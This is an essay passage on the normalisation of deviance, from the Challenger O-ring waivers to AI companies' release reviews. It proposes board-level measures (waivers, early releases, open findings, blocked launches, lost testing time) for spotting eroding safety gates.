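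The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers who approved the launch mostly followed the rules and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable. This contradicts the common explanation that they broke the rules and gambled with people's lives under pressure from the schedule. Engineers had first found O-ring damage in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any damage, but they analysed it and decided it was tolerable, and the shuttle flew again. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

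NASA had a gate for the O-ring problem. According to the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, the manager of the booster project imposed a formal launch constraint in July 1985 because of the O-rings, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

Each safe flight was weaker evidence for the next waiver than it seemed. Challenger's final mission was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.96²⁴). Nobody can tell from a run that short whether a system is safe or will fail within a few years.

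The same could happen with the office assistant. Suppose the company waives the night-time drill for stopping payments, and nothing goes wrong for two weeks. At the next meeting, someone cites those two weeks as a reason to extend the waiver. After six months, nobody has broken a rule, because someone signed every extension, but new employees may not know that the drill was ever required.

It is therefore more useful to look for renewed waivers, or for sentences like "we accepted this last time" in release records, because looking for people who break the rules would miss the problem. Whoever renews a waiver should have to compare the situation with the original criterion, not the last exception, just as reviewers should compare a series of small changes with the last version they assessed.

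The weakness of holding a company to its original criterion is that the criterion may have been wrong. When Anthropic missed its three-month deadline for evaluations in 2024 and then extended the interval to six months, it may have been correcting a deadline that served no purpose, or it may have been changing its standard to match its performance. Outsiders can't easily tell which, but it helps if a company changes a criterion openly, when no release is waiting, and gives reasons other than how hard it is to meet.

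### What a board could track

Executives who want to launch usually also prepare the board's reports, so directors may hear about these failures only after an accident. Receiving a few figures regularly would give directors a better chance of spotting the failures earlier. The table lists five such figures and how each can mislead.

| Measure | How to count it | When to worry | How it can mislead |
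|---|---|---|---|
| Waivers granted | For each release criterion, with renewals shown separately | The same criterion keeps appearing, or someone renews a waiver twice | Teams may weaken a criterion so that they no longer need a waiver |
| Releases before sign-off | Compare the time each change went live with the time on its approval | Any at all | Pilots and partners' tests may be missing from the records |
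| Findings left open | Problems that reviewers raised and nobody has fixed, by severity and age | The oldest serious findings get older every quarter | Reviewers may stop writing findings down, or managers may mark them "accepted" |
| Launches stopped or changed | Releases that a review blocked, delayed or altered, out of all those reviewed | None for a long time | Teams may fix problems before the review, and blocking trivial releases can raise the number |
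| Testing time lost | Planned days of testing minus actual days | The loss grows as launch dates get closer | Planners may promise less testing from the start |

Internal auditors should take the figures from the deployment system and the review records, because a product team that reports its own early releases has an obvious reason to leave some out. A list of every model answering real users could have included the Indian test of GPT-4, which would not have appeared in a list of approved releases.

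The number of launches stopped needs the most careful interpretation. Suppose reviewers examined 40 releases in a year and stopped none. If about one release in ten should be stopped, competent reviewers would have only a 1.5% chance of stopping none (0.9⁴⁰), so the board should suspect the reviews. If only one in 50 should be stopped, the chance is 45%, and a year without a refusal means very little. The board therefore needs its own estimate of how often releases have serious problems, which it could get by asking an outside team to review a few of them from scratch.

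The measures are also more informative together. A fall in open findings is good news if reviewers are still raising as many new ones as before. If new findings have fallen too, and two experienced reviewers have just left, reviewers may have given up on raising problems. Directors could ask the two who left whether this is so, without executives in the room.

Some events shouldn't wait for a quarterly report. An organisation could alert a named director within a day or two when a release goes live before sign-off, the same waiver is renewed for a second time, or an executive overrules a reviewer on a serious risk. The director needs the power to have the release switched off while the board investigates, or the alert is only a notification.
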